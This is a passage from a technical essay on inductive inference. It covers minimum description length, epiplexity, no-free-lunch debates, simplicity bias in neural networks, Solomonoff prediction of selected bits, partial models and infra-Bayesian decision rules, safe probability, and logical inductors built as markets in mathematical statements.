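| 50,000 bits, 1% errors | 50,800 | 58,100 | **130,800** | 858,000 |
| 500,000 bits, no errors | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | **500,000** |

With a million symbols, the method chooses a model that has been wrong 10,000 times over one that has been right every time. Manfred raised this puzzle about overfitting. The method makes this choice because the perfect model is 450,000 bits longer, while correcting the other model's errors takes only 80,800 bits. With ten million symbols, correcting the errors takes more bits than the perfect model's extra length adds, so the method chooses the perfect model.

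A two-part code also has a regret bound. It uses the model that gives the shortest total message, so for any data the message is at most $L(H)$ bits longer than the log loss of any model $H$. A Bayesian mixture with weights $2^{-L(H)}$ has the same bound.

However, a rule that summarizes the past well can predict the next symbol badly. Take 1,000 rules of equal length. On day $t$, rule $t$ predicts a 1 and the others predict a 0, and every outcome is a 0. Someone who always uses the shortest description, and settles ties by taking the first rule on the list, picks the one rule that is about to fail and so is wrong on each of the first 999 days. Over those days, a mixture of the same rules gives the wrong symbol a probability that starts at 1/1,000 and never exceeds one half, and it loses about 10 bits in total. Averaging is safer than selection here, though it can also go wrong when every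 model is false, as in the regression with the wrong noise.

### Adding a limit on computation

Nothing in a two-part code limits how long the model may run, so the best description of the data may be a program that nobody has time to use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add that limit. They consider only programs that can draw samples and calculate probabilities within $T$ steps, and choose the one with the smallest expected total:

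$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\;\big\{|P| + \mathbf{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\big\}.$$

The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with limited time can learn, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure the part that looks random to that observer. In the example with a million symbols, epiplexity is 50,000 bits and time-bounded entropy is 80,800 bits. If the 50,000-bit model is too slow, the 5,000-bit model replaces it, so epiplexity falls to 5,000 bits and time-bounded entropy rises to 469,000 bits.

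The definition gives a sensible result for secure pseudorandom generators. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the generators' output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Surprisingly, this also means that the best model for a limited observer may be longer than the program that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of cells updated in steps by a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The network saw a random row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which is periodic, it learned everything quickly. Under rule 30 it learned nothing, because the result looked random. Under rule 54 it kept improving, which is consistent with it learning the moving patterns that the rule produces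 and what happens when they collide.

Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that work through the steps in between. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more. Above a certain compute budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule itself. So a predictor with little computation may need to learn many shortcuts where one with more computation needs only a short rule. A resource-limited predictor that prefers short programs will therefore choose the wrong ones when the short programs are too slow for it to run.

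Nobody can search every program that runs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their quick estimate is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss averages half a bit above its final value over a billion training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), the estimate is 500 million bits. This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and assumes a chain rule for descriptions that can fail under a time limit. A more careful method trains a student network on samples produced by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples given the student's current predictions. It usually takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimates are typically several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.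 *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a signal that is quick to compute and that a network could train on directly.

The proven results also fall short of the measurements. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least like the logarithm of their length. For a million bits of data, that is only about 20 bits of structure, up to a constant factor.

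Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data. A network trained on chess games with the final position before the moves had a higher loss than one trained with the moves first, but also a higher epiplexity. After further training, the first network was clearly better at judging who was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. They emphasize that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. Epiplexity identifies the best model for a predictor within the time limit, but does not guarantee that the predictor will find it.

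### When the best model is bad

All these guarantees depend on how good the best available model is. If the best of $2^{100}$ models mislabels 45% of emails, the learner with 14,900 examples may end up with one that mislabels 55%. We would like to prove that some methods are good without assuming anything about the available models, but people who think this is impossible usually cite the no-free-lunch theorems.

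Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorems with an example in which someone predicts, each morning for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Every rule is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three days in exactly one. Of the other six histories, it makes one mistake in three and two mistakes in the other three. Every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average over the eight histories. David Wolpert, who proved theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on data held back for testing, would then be no more justified than picking the method that does worst.

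The average is again the weak point, because it assumes that the past carries no information about the future. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, argues that the uniform distribution over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can compute, so its supporters are certain in advance that the world is irregular. Wolpert replied that the burden of proof is on a method's user to show that the real distribution over situations favours it. He added that methods also perform equally well when averaged over the possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this higher-level average also needs justification, and that there is no obvious reason to think learning situations come from any distribution at all.

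A weaker statement holds without the average. For every rule that draws a conclusion from data alone, there is some situation in which it fails and another rule succeeds. Putnam's diagonal argument is an example.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard methods are not rules of this kind, because they take a class of models as a second input. If the class is reasonably small and there are enough independent examples, the model that fits the examples best is nearly the best in the class, and the one that fits them worst is nearly the worst. Picking the best-fitting model is therefore the better method, whatever the class contains. The same goes for cross-validation. In a simple version, $k$ methods are trained on half of $n$ examples, and the other half is used to choose between them. The expected error of the chosen method is at most $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ above that of the best method,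 or 2.6 percentage points for 1,000 methods and 10,000 examples.

This justification is relative to the class, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no class has an absolute one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any reason for thinking a class is good rests on earlier inductions, which need a justification in turn. They also grant that their account doesn't explain why people's inferences succeed as often as they do. So their account defends the methods against Wolpert, but it gives little help to an investor whose 1,000 forecasting methods may all be useless.

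Schurz tries to justify scientific induction through what he calls meta-induction, which applies induction to the success of prediction methods. Sterkenburg notes that regret bounds for expert advice are at the core of this approach. These mathematical results show that someone who weights the available methods by their past success will do about as well as the best of them in the long run, in any possible world. Schurz adds that scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, such as fortune-telling, so a person who follows past success has a reason to use it now. The argument avoids the usual circularity because the regret bounds don't assume that the future will resemble the past.

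The regret bound is also compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. On coin tosses, every method is wrong half the time on average, so the bound guarantees only that the predictor will do about as badly as the rest. Schurz's argument supports a long-run policy, not a particular forecast. If scientific induction stopped working tomorrow, a meta-inductivist would continue to trust it for a while, and the bound would permit the resulting losses. The policy also does not cover methods outside the pool.

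### Simplicity in neural networks

Neural networks are the most obvious case in which the available models turned out to be good, and the standard bounds do not explain why. In a comment on Manfred's post, V_V remarked that bounds for such flexible models always come out terrible and don't reflect how well the models do in practice. For example, a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 possible input combinations, so its behaviour amounts to a table of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ such tables. After 64 examples, the bound for a class that contains a perfect model allows an error rate of 1.46, which rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

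Part of the explanation may be that networks are biased towards simple tables. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that networks with random weights mostly produce tables that compress well. This left open whether the bias causes the good performance, since researchers couldn't easily change the bias and see what happened.

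Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied this preference by using ten-layer networks with a type of unit for which a wider spread of random starting weights weakens it. For each spread, they drew 100 million random networks and recorded which tables came up, measuring complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64.

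About $2^{64}$ tables fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. Networks with a spread of 1 did much better than those with a spread of 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

The difference comes from two opposing exponentials. The number of tables with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. With a spread of 1, the probability of each table falls roughly like $2^{-K}$, so the two cancel and a random network is about equally likely to produce a table of any complexity. With a spread of 8, the simplest tables still have about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but this bias is too weak to offset the number of complex tables, so the network nearly always produces a complex one.

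Such a preference can also make the bound informative. If we divide the failure chance $\delta$ among the tables in proportion to the network's starting probabilities, the allowed error after 64 examples for a table with probability $2^{-20}$ is 0.29 instead of 1.46.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports two further tests. In the first, multiplying the starting probability of each complexity level by the chance that its most accurate tables fit the training data predicted well what trained networks learn. In the second, on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, a wider spread again led to more errors, though these problems were too large for the full calculation. The researchers could not strengthen the preference for simplicity much beyond its natural level, and they leave open why some networks that generalize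 do so better than others.

Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between the learner they study and Solomonoff induction, because both keep every hypothesis and give simpler ones exponentially more weight. Sterkenburg considers this link unhelpful and perhaps meaningless, because every predictor favours whatever is short in some code, and the preference found here matches one popular family of compression programs. Calling the learner a stand-in for the universal mixture implies a guarantee that no computable learner has. He would treat the finding as a starting point for asking which data suit this preference.

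Sterkenburg is right about the link, but the experiment doesn't depend on it. The experiment changes the preference but not the data, and performance changes as predicted, which is good evidence that this particular assumption matters. The result also suggests where networks should fail. A long table filled by a secure pseudorandom generator has a short program but no repeated patterns for Lempel-Ziv compression to find, and if half the table were hidden, no efficient learner could fill it in. Mingard and colleagues leave open why so much of the data people care about is simple in the way that networks favour.

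## Models that predict only part of the data

Data with no simple description as a whole can still have simple features. Suppose someone chooses the odd-numbered bits of a sequence in any way at all, and each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it:

$$00\;\,11\;\,11\;\,00\;\,11\;\,00\;\,00\;\,11\dots$$

Neither of Solomonoff induction's guarantees implies that it will learn to predict the even bits. The convergence theorem requires a computable source for the whole sequence, and the odd bits may not have one. The regret bound does apply, but it adds up the loss on all the bits, so gains on the odd bits could offset endless losses on the even ones.

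Sequences that are only partly predictable are common in practice. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of a program that reads handwritten characters. The images may arrive in an order that no simple process explains, but each label depends on its image in a fairly simple way.

### Learning the copied bits

Lattimore and colleagues consider any computable rule that uses the past bits to either predict the next bit or abstain. They rescale the universal mixture so that its probabilities for the next bit add up to 1. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence, all correct, then the probability the rescaled mixture gives to the predicted bits approaches 1. The result does not cover bits on which the rule abstains.

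To see why, suppose the latest odd bit is a 1. The mixture's probability for a 0 comes from programs whose output has followed the pattern so far but breaks it at the next bit. Since the rule is computable, we can check each program's output as it runs and stop the program at its first broken pair. This turns each of these programs into one that prints a finite string and stops. But on any infinite sequence, among all programs whose output begins with the first $n$ bits, the share of the weight held by those that print exactly these bits and stop tends to zero as $n$ grows. The mixture's probability for a 0 therefore tends to zero as well.

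The proof relied on a private communication for that last fact. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) notes that no public version could be found. It also gives upper bounds on how fast the errors shrink, which the 2011 paper had left as an open question.

Without rescaling, the mixture can fail to converge on the copied bits, because at some points nearly all of its weight may be on programs that will never print anything again. To find such a point, we choose a number $n$ and start with the empty string. Whenever a search finds a bit that would extend the string to one with probability above $2^{-n}$, we add the opposite bit. Each step rules out at least $2^{-n}$ of the probability, so the string must eventually stop growing. Its two possible continuations then have a total probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. The string itself is much more probable, at least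 about $1/n^2$, because a program that contains $n$ can print it and then search forever for a next step. For $n = 100$, ignoring constant factors, all but about $10^{-26}$ of the weight is on programs that print nothing more.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and double every bit. On the resulting sequence, the probability of the correct copy keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. (Wyeth and Hutter's environment that copies the agent's actions has the same structure.)

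Rescaling divides the weight of the programs that output no next bit among the programs that do, in proportion to their weights. In the earlier example of a program that stops after three 1s, this raises the probability of another 1 from 1/2 to 0.9. Rescaling usually makes little difference in the long run, so the result surprised Lattimore and colleagues. The failure is mild, however, because the correct copy becomes far more probable than the wrong bit in both versions. Someone who always guesses the more probable bit therefore makes only finitely many mistakes on the even bits with either version.

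The theorem also requires the rule to decide in finite time whether to abstain. Suppose the bits record which programs halt. A rule could run each program and predict a 1 if it halts, but if the program never halts, the rule would run forever without deciding to abstain. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the mixture can't learn from every rule of this kind. They also left open what happens when the pattern is random, for example when each even bit copies its predecessor 90% of the time.

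### Filtered data

The copied bits become easy to predict if we replace each pair with a 0 when its two bits agree and a 1 when they differ. The result is a run of 0s, on which even Laplace's rule of succession loses only about 20 bits in a million pairs.

Manfred proposes this as a general method. A predictor smooths its data or filters out the noise, finds an accurate model of the processed data, and uses it to predict how they will continue. If the original data have a computable source, any computable function of them does too, so the usual guarantee still applies. On this view, a fitted curve can predict a smoothed version of the future because it is a nearly exact model of a smoothed version of the past.

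High accuracy on processed data can be useless, though. An investor who averages a share's price over the last 100 days already knows 99 of the 100 prices in tomorrow's average. An unexpected price change of 1% moves that average by only about 0.01%, so the forecast errors are about a hundred times smaller, but the forecasts contain no new information about tomorrow's price. Replacing every observation with a 0 would make prediction perfect. The right filter therefore depends on what the forecast is for. In the discussion of Manfred's post, jacob_cannell similarly argued for training on specific tasks, because a system that predicts all its observations wastes much of its effort on details that no task needs.

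### Coarse rules

A coarse-graining keeps some properties of a complicated system and predicts them with a simpler rule. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* illustrates this with cellular automata. In a small example, each cell in a row of 0s and 1s becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 otherwise. After two updates, a cell is 1 exactly when it originally differed from the cell two places to its right.

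We can divide the row into pairs and record only whether the two cells in each pair are the same or different. After two updates, a pair is "different" exactly when its old label differed from that of the pair on its right. This coarse rule has no exceptions, because all arrangements of cells with the same labels lead to the same new labels. In general, a coarse rule is exact when the coarse description of the next state depends only on the coarse description of the present one.

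Suppose we instead record only whether each pair is empty (00) or contains a 1. A natural rule predicts that a pair will be empty after two updates if and only if it and its right-hand neighbour are both empty now. This is right for 13 of the 16 possible arrangements of two pairs. It fails for the three in which the pairs are identical and contain a 1, because they cancel out and leave an empty pair. If all the arrangements are equally likely, the rule is right 81% of the time, while always guessing "contains a 1" is right 75% of the time.

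An inexact rule can beat chance because most of the detailed states consistent with what we know obey it. But the exceptions must be rare in practice as well as few in number. If the row is 01010101..., every pair contains a 1 and is about to become empty, so the rule is wrong about all of them. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* therefore claims an advantage only when the simple model is likely to be a coarse-graining of the true program.

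Manfred saw a further problem for someone who knows the laws of physics but still needs a simplified model to guess which chute a ball will land in after passing through an elaborate machine. Using the model should not mean believing that the machine breaks those laws. An exact coarse rule follows from the detailed laws, so there is no conflict. But an inexact rule contradicts them if we treat it as a full account of the machine, as a Bayesian who compares complete hypotheses must.

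### A model as a set of distributions

One solution is to let a model make claims about some features of the data and none about the rest. Formally, such a partial model is a set of probability distributions. For the copied bits, the set is

$$C = \{\mu : \mu(x_{2k} = x_{2k-1}) = 1 \text{ for every } k\}.$$

The set contains a sequence of coin tosses with every toss written twice, a sequence of all 1s, and any incomputable sequence with its bits doubled. It is convex, so any weighted average of its members is also a member. A physical law and a statistical regularity can both be true partial models of the same machine, because the machine's real distribution can belong to both sets.

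Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proves that a predictor can learn from any countable list of partial models. If the true source belongs to one of the sets, then with probability 1 the forecasts approach that set, conditioned on the data so far. For the copied bits, the forecast probability of a match goes to 1, even for a pair several places ahead. This holds even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts. If the source belongs to several of the sets, the forecasts approach each of them.

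The predictor works like a betting market. For each partial model, imaginary gamblers look for bets that are profitable on average under every distribution in the set. If the forecast gives a match a probability of 0.8, a gambler can pay 0.8 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the pair matches, and so gain 0.2. The predictor sets its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which limits what each of them can win. If this gambler can win at most 20 in total, the forecast can be 0.8 or lower at most 100 times.

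The theorem has serious limitations. Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but does not analyse the time needed to compute them, and the result holds only in the limit. The convergence is also weaker than in the Bayesian case, where a predictor that has learned the true source can be trusted about the arbitrarily distant future. Kosoy's theorem requires choosing beforehand how much weight to give to prediction errors at different distances into the future.

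Kosoy notes that, for predicting only the next bit, an existing method called sleeping experts covers patterns like the copied bits. An ordinary computer can run this method, in which each expert is a rule that may abstain. While an expert abstains, the forecaster treats its prediction as identical to the mixture's, so its weight doesn't change and the usual regret bound applies only to the bits it does predict. If the copying rule is one of 1,000 equally weighted experts, the mixture's total loss on the even bits is at most about 10 bits, whatever the odd bits are.

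Partial models can also express things that abstaining rules cannot. In one of Kosoy's examples, there are three possible observations, and the model's only constraint is that each always has a probability of at least 0.1. This holds for any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

### Acting on a partial model

A partial model may not tell us what to do, because different distributions in the set can favour different actions. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, resolves this by choosing the action with the best worst case:

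$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbf{E}_\mu[r].$$

Here $M(a)$ is the set of distributions over outcomes that the model allows after action $a$, and $r$ is the reward.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how partial models combine with ordinary probabilities. Suppose an action guarantees an average reward of 8 under one partial model and 2 under another. An agent that gives the models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 averages the two guarantees and values the action at 7.4. An agent that can't assign them probabilities faces what economists call Knightian uncertainty. It merges the two sets and values the action at 2, the lower guarantee. Only the second agent would prefer a certain reward of 3 to the action.

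Aryal and colleagues also built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the situation does not change from one choice to the next. It had lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian agent in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. This suggests that the software works, but it is little evidence that the rule is a good one, because the agent was designed to do well in the worst case.

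The theory also has regret bounds. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses any distribution that the true partial model allows. The learner doesn't know which model on the list is true. Its regret is

$$R_T = T\,\max_a\min_{\mu\in M^*(a)}\mathbf{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $M^*$ is the true model. The comparison is with someone who knows the true model and plays it safe, not with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of an investor facing rivals who study the investor's past trades and try to profit from them. A partial model could describe ordinary price movements and leave the rivals' behaviour open.

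Appel and Kosoy prove that a learner moving between $S$ states with $A$ possible actions, over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, can keep its regret to at most about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million episodes, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. No such bound is possible when regret is measured against the best action in hindsight, because for some problems of this type that regret must grow exponentially with $H$.

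Their algorithm is not efficient. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studied a version with linear rewards, had already listed efficient computation as an important open problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) solves it for one special case. In that case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each partial model is a set of linear equations that the action and the average outcome must satisfy.

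The learner keeps a region of action-outcome combinations that it considers possible, starting with a very small one. It picks the action whose worst case within the region is best and repeats it. If the average outcome falls too far outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only like $\log T$. The learner may never discover the whole true model, but it misses only possibilities that the adversary never uses. The method has a regret of about $\sqrt T$ and runs in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of about $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.

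Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all lists of probabilities that add up to 1. With a simplex, even finding the best action for a known model is hard. This is discouraging for sequence prediction, since a simplex is the natural choice when each outcome is one of a few symbols. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where learning the model is hard even though finding the best action for a known model is easy.

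### Is pessimism arbitrary?

In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of work with Hutter, Cole Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic about what one doesn't know. An optimist could just as well choose the action with the best possible outcome, and someone more moderate could average the best and worst cases.

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that an agent following the worst-case rule assumes the worst only about what its models leave open. If it has learned a partial model in which roofs rarely collapse, it will go indoors without fear. They also point out that any rule that averages the best and worst cases recommends an action that is optimal under the worst-case rule for some smaller set of distributions. This shows that the worst-case rule is flexible, but not how large the set should be. A commenter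 on Wyeth's post defended the rule more intuitively, arguing that an agent can't steer what it can't predict, so those parts of the world will usually turn out worse than the parts it controls. That argument supports expecting mediocre results, but not the worst possible ones.

The best argument for using the worst case is that someone who knows only the partial model can count on doing at least that well. This makes it a natural standard for a guarantee, even if it is sometimes too cautious as a guide to action. The guarantee can also be nearly worthless, for instance if the true model allows a ruinous outcome after every action. Kosoy's forecasting theorem avoids the dispute because it concerns only probabilities.

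### Missing probability as missing predictions

Solomonoff's mixture includes models that make no predictions about part of the data, since some programs stop printing. One common interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends, or that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions. The semimeasure $\nu$ then represents its core, the set of all probability distributions $p$ with $p(A) \ge \nu(A)$ for every event $A$.

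In the simplest example, half of the probability is missing from the start and the other half is distributed like fair coin flips. The first bit is therefore a 1 with probability 1/4 and a 0 with probability 1/4. The distributions in the core divide the missing half in every possible way, so the probability that the first bit is a 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

Consider a bet that pays 10 if the first bit is a 1 and 2 if it is a 0. If missing probability means that the sequence ends and nothing is paid, the bet is worth $10/4 + 2/4 = 3$. If we rescale the probabilities to 1/2 each, it is worth 6. The worst distribution in the core gives it a value of $10/4 + 2\times 3/4 = 4$. The Choquet integral, a generalization of the average, gives the same answer directly from the semimeasure:

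$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db = 2\times 1 + 8\times\tfrac14 = 4.$$

The payoff $f$ is certain to be at least 2, and it exceeds 2 with a guaranteed probability of only 1/4.

For this kind of semimeasure, Wyeth and Hutter show that the integral always equals the worst case over the core. If the lowest possible reward is 0, it also equals the usual formula for an agent that might die, because dying then has the same value as surviving and receiving no more reward. For other rewards, the two readings can give different values, as in the bet above. Treating the gap as ignorance can also make values easier to approximate. But Wyeth and Hutter say that their reading does not by itself justify pessimism, and that a well-founded way of rescaling might be better.

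Wyeth's informal account uses the same idea to explain the result about copied bits. If the missing probability is merely unassigned, it makes sense to divide it among the programs that are still predicting, and the rescaled mixture does learn more. Wyeth adds that a predictor with limited time has a second source of missing probability, programs that have not yet had time to print their next bit, and could treat it the same way. This is a sensible way to handle unfinished computations, but it doesn't give the mixture true partial models, because a program that stops printing for good can't skip the odd bits and still predict the even ones.

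### A false distribution that is safe to use

A forecaster can use a single distribution instead of a whole set and state which questions it is good for. In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) calls a distribution safe for a given kind of prediction if those predictions turn out as well, on average, as they would if the distribution were true. This must hold for every distribution in the set that represents what the forecaster knows. For example, some models that sort documents by topic assume that the words in a text are independent draws. They sort documents well but shouldn't be used to predict the next word.

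Grünwald's main example involves two yes-or-no variables, which could be whether a train is on time and whether it rains. Suppose the train is on time on 90% of days, but we have no idea how rain affects it. It might be late only on rainy days or only on dry ones. If we update each possible distribution separately after seeing the weather, the probability of an on-time train can be anything from 0 to 1, whether the day is rainy or dry. Either observation seems to leave us knowing less than before, which statisticians call dilation.

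Grünwald recommends ignoring the weather and using 90% every day. For an even-money bet of 1 on punctuality, this forecast implies an average gain of 0.8 a day, which is the true average under every distribution in the set. The forecast is therefore safe for this bet, even though it may be badly wrong on rainy days.

Relying on a constant 90% chance that the train will be on time is unsafe if the stakes depend on the weather. Suppose a bettor bets at even odds that the train will be on time, staking 10 on rainy days and 1 on dry ones, and the train is late exactly when it rains, on 10% of days. Using 90% every day, the bettor expects to gain an average of 1.52 a day, but actually wins 1 on nine days out of ten and loses 10 on the other, for an average loss of 0.1 a day.

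An infra-Bayesian agent makes the same decision about the fixed bet in a different way. When it updates, it keeps track of what its plan would have earned in the cases the observation has ruled out. Suppose the plan is to bet every day, and it rains. If the agent goes ahead, its overall average stays at 0.8 under every distribution. If it backs out on rainy days, only the dry-day bets remain, and these would lose an average of 0.1 a day overall if the only dry days were the 10% on which the train is late. The agent therefore sticks to its plan, whereas a pessimist who updated each distribution separately would refuse to bet in any weather.

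Checking for safety can also expose mistakes quickly. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. Many people then give the chosen door a probability of 1/2, whichever door the host opened. But the probabilities for the two cases must average to the original 1/3, which is impossible if both are 1/2. Grünwald points out that this answer therefore fails even the weakest kind of safety.

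The approach also answers Manfred's worry about physics. A crude model of the machine with the chutes may contradict physical law in its details and still be safe for predicting where the ball lands. But a proof of safety, like Kosoy's theorem, requires a set of distributions that contains the true one. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to include a list of which inferences are safe, but concedes that the present theory is too complicated for that to become common practice.

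## Predictors judged by tests of limited power

Grünwald calls a distribution safe if predictions of a chosen kind turn out as well as they would if the distribution were true. A similar standard suits predictors with limited computing time, if we choose the tests by how much computation they take. Such a predictor is good enough if no test with comparable limits can find a systematic fault in its forecasts. It may still be wrong in ways that only a much more powerful test could detect.

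### Uncertainty about calculations

This standard makes sense even for questions that involve no chance, such as the last digit of the googolth ($10^{100}$th) prime. The digit is fixed, but no existing computer could find it. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run these endings are equally common. Manfred therefore thinks that a program without the time to calculate the digit should give each of the four a probability of 1/4.

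Ordinary probability theory forbids this answer. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the googolth prime ends in 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it does, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, note that people have recognized the problem since at least 1950.

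The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In mathematics, a bookmaker can construct such bets just by knowing a digit that the other person hasn't had time to calculate. It seems harsh to call the loser irrational for this, so one can weaken the argument by considering only bookmakers whose computing time is also limited.

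We can't tell from a single digit whether 1/4 was a good forecast, so we need a series of similar questions, such as the last digits of the 10th prime, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on. A critic could look for a rule that picks out cases in which 7 appears more than a quarter of the time. If no rule that runs in a reasonable time succeeds, nobody with similar limits can do systematically better than 1/4.

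### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They imagine a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. The market sets new prices each day, while a theorem prover slowly extends a list of proved sentences. By day $n$ it might list every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

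Each critic is a trader, a program that prints a trading plan for each day. The plan gives the number of shares of each sentence that the trader would buy or sell at any given prices. The trader must print the plan for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, and the amounts must change continuously with the prices.

Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so the market can't wait for every share to pay out. Instead, it values a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything proved so far true. Let $W(T_i)$ be the value in world $W$ of what the trader bought and sold on day $i$, minus what it paid. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

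$$\Big\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n) : n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and can gain without bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

For example, suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. So a logical inductor can't keep that price forever.

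Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither has been proved individually. If the prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world. A trader can therefore correct one small inconsistency in the prices without having any view about the rest of mathematics, whereas each expert in a Bayesian mixture has to predict the data.

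### Finding the prices

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues first list all the polynomial-time traders. They give each trader every whole-number budget, and reduce its trades whenever it might otherwise lose more than $b$ dollars in some plausible world. They then combine all of these into one large trading firm, in which the $k$-th trader with budget $b$ trades at $2^{-k-b}$ times its normal size. The whole firm can lose at most

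$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

The remaining task is to find prices at which this one firm can't make money, which is difficult because its trades depend on the prices. Suppose the firm contains two traders, and there is a single sentence with price $p$. One trader buys $2(0.7-p)$ shares and the other buys $0.4-p$, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy $1.8-3p$ shares, which is zero at a price of 0.6, a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.4.

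With many sentences, we can adjust each price $p_\phi$ by adding the number of shares $T_\phi(p)$ that the firm would buy:

$$p_\phi \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\,\min(1,\,p_\phi+T_\phi(p))\big).$$

This is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the map leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm searches through fractions until it gets close enough to a fixed point that the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, or less than one dollar over all time.

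Suppose the $k$-th trader with budget $b$ has gained $G$ dollars in some plausible world. The other traders have lost at most 2 dollars between them, so the firm has gained at least $2^{-k-b}G-2$. The firm gains less than 1 dollar, so $G$ must be below $3\times2^{k+b}$, and no trader can gain without bound.

The traders' plans have to be continuous because sentences can refer to the market itself. One such sentence is "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would balance their trades. With continuous plans, the price settles so close to 50 cents that traders can't reliably tell which side it is on. A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction by answering at random.

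### What a logical inductor learns

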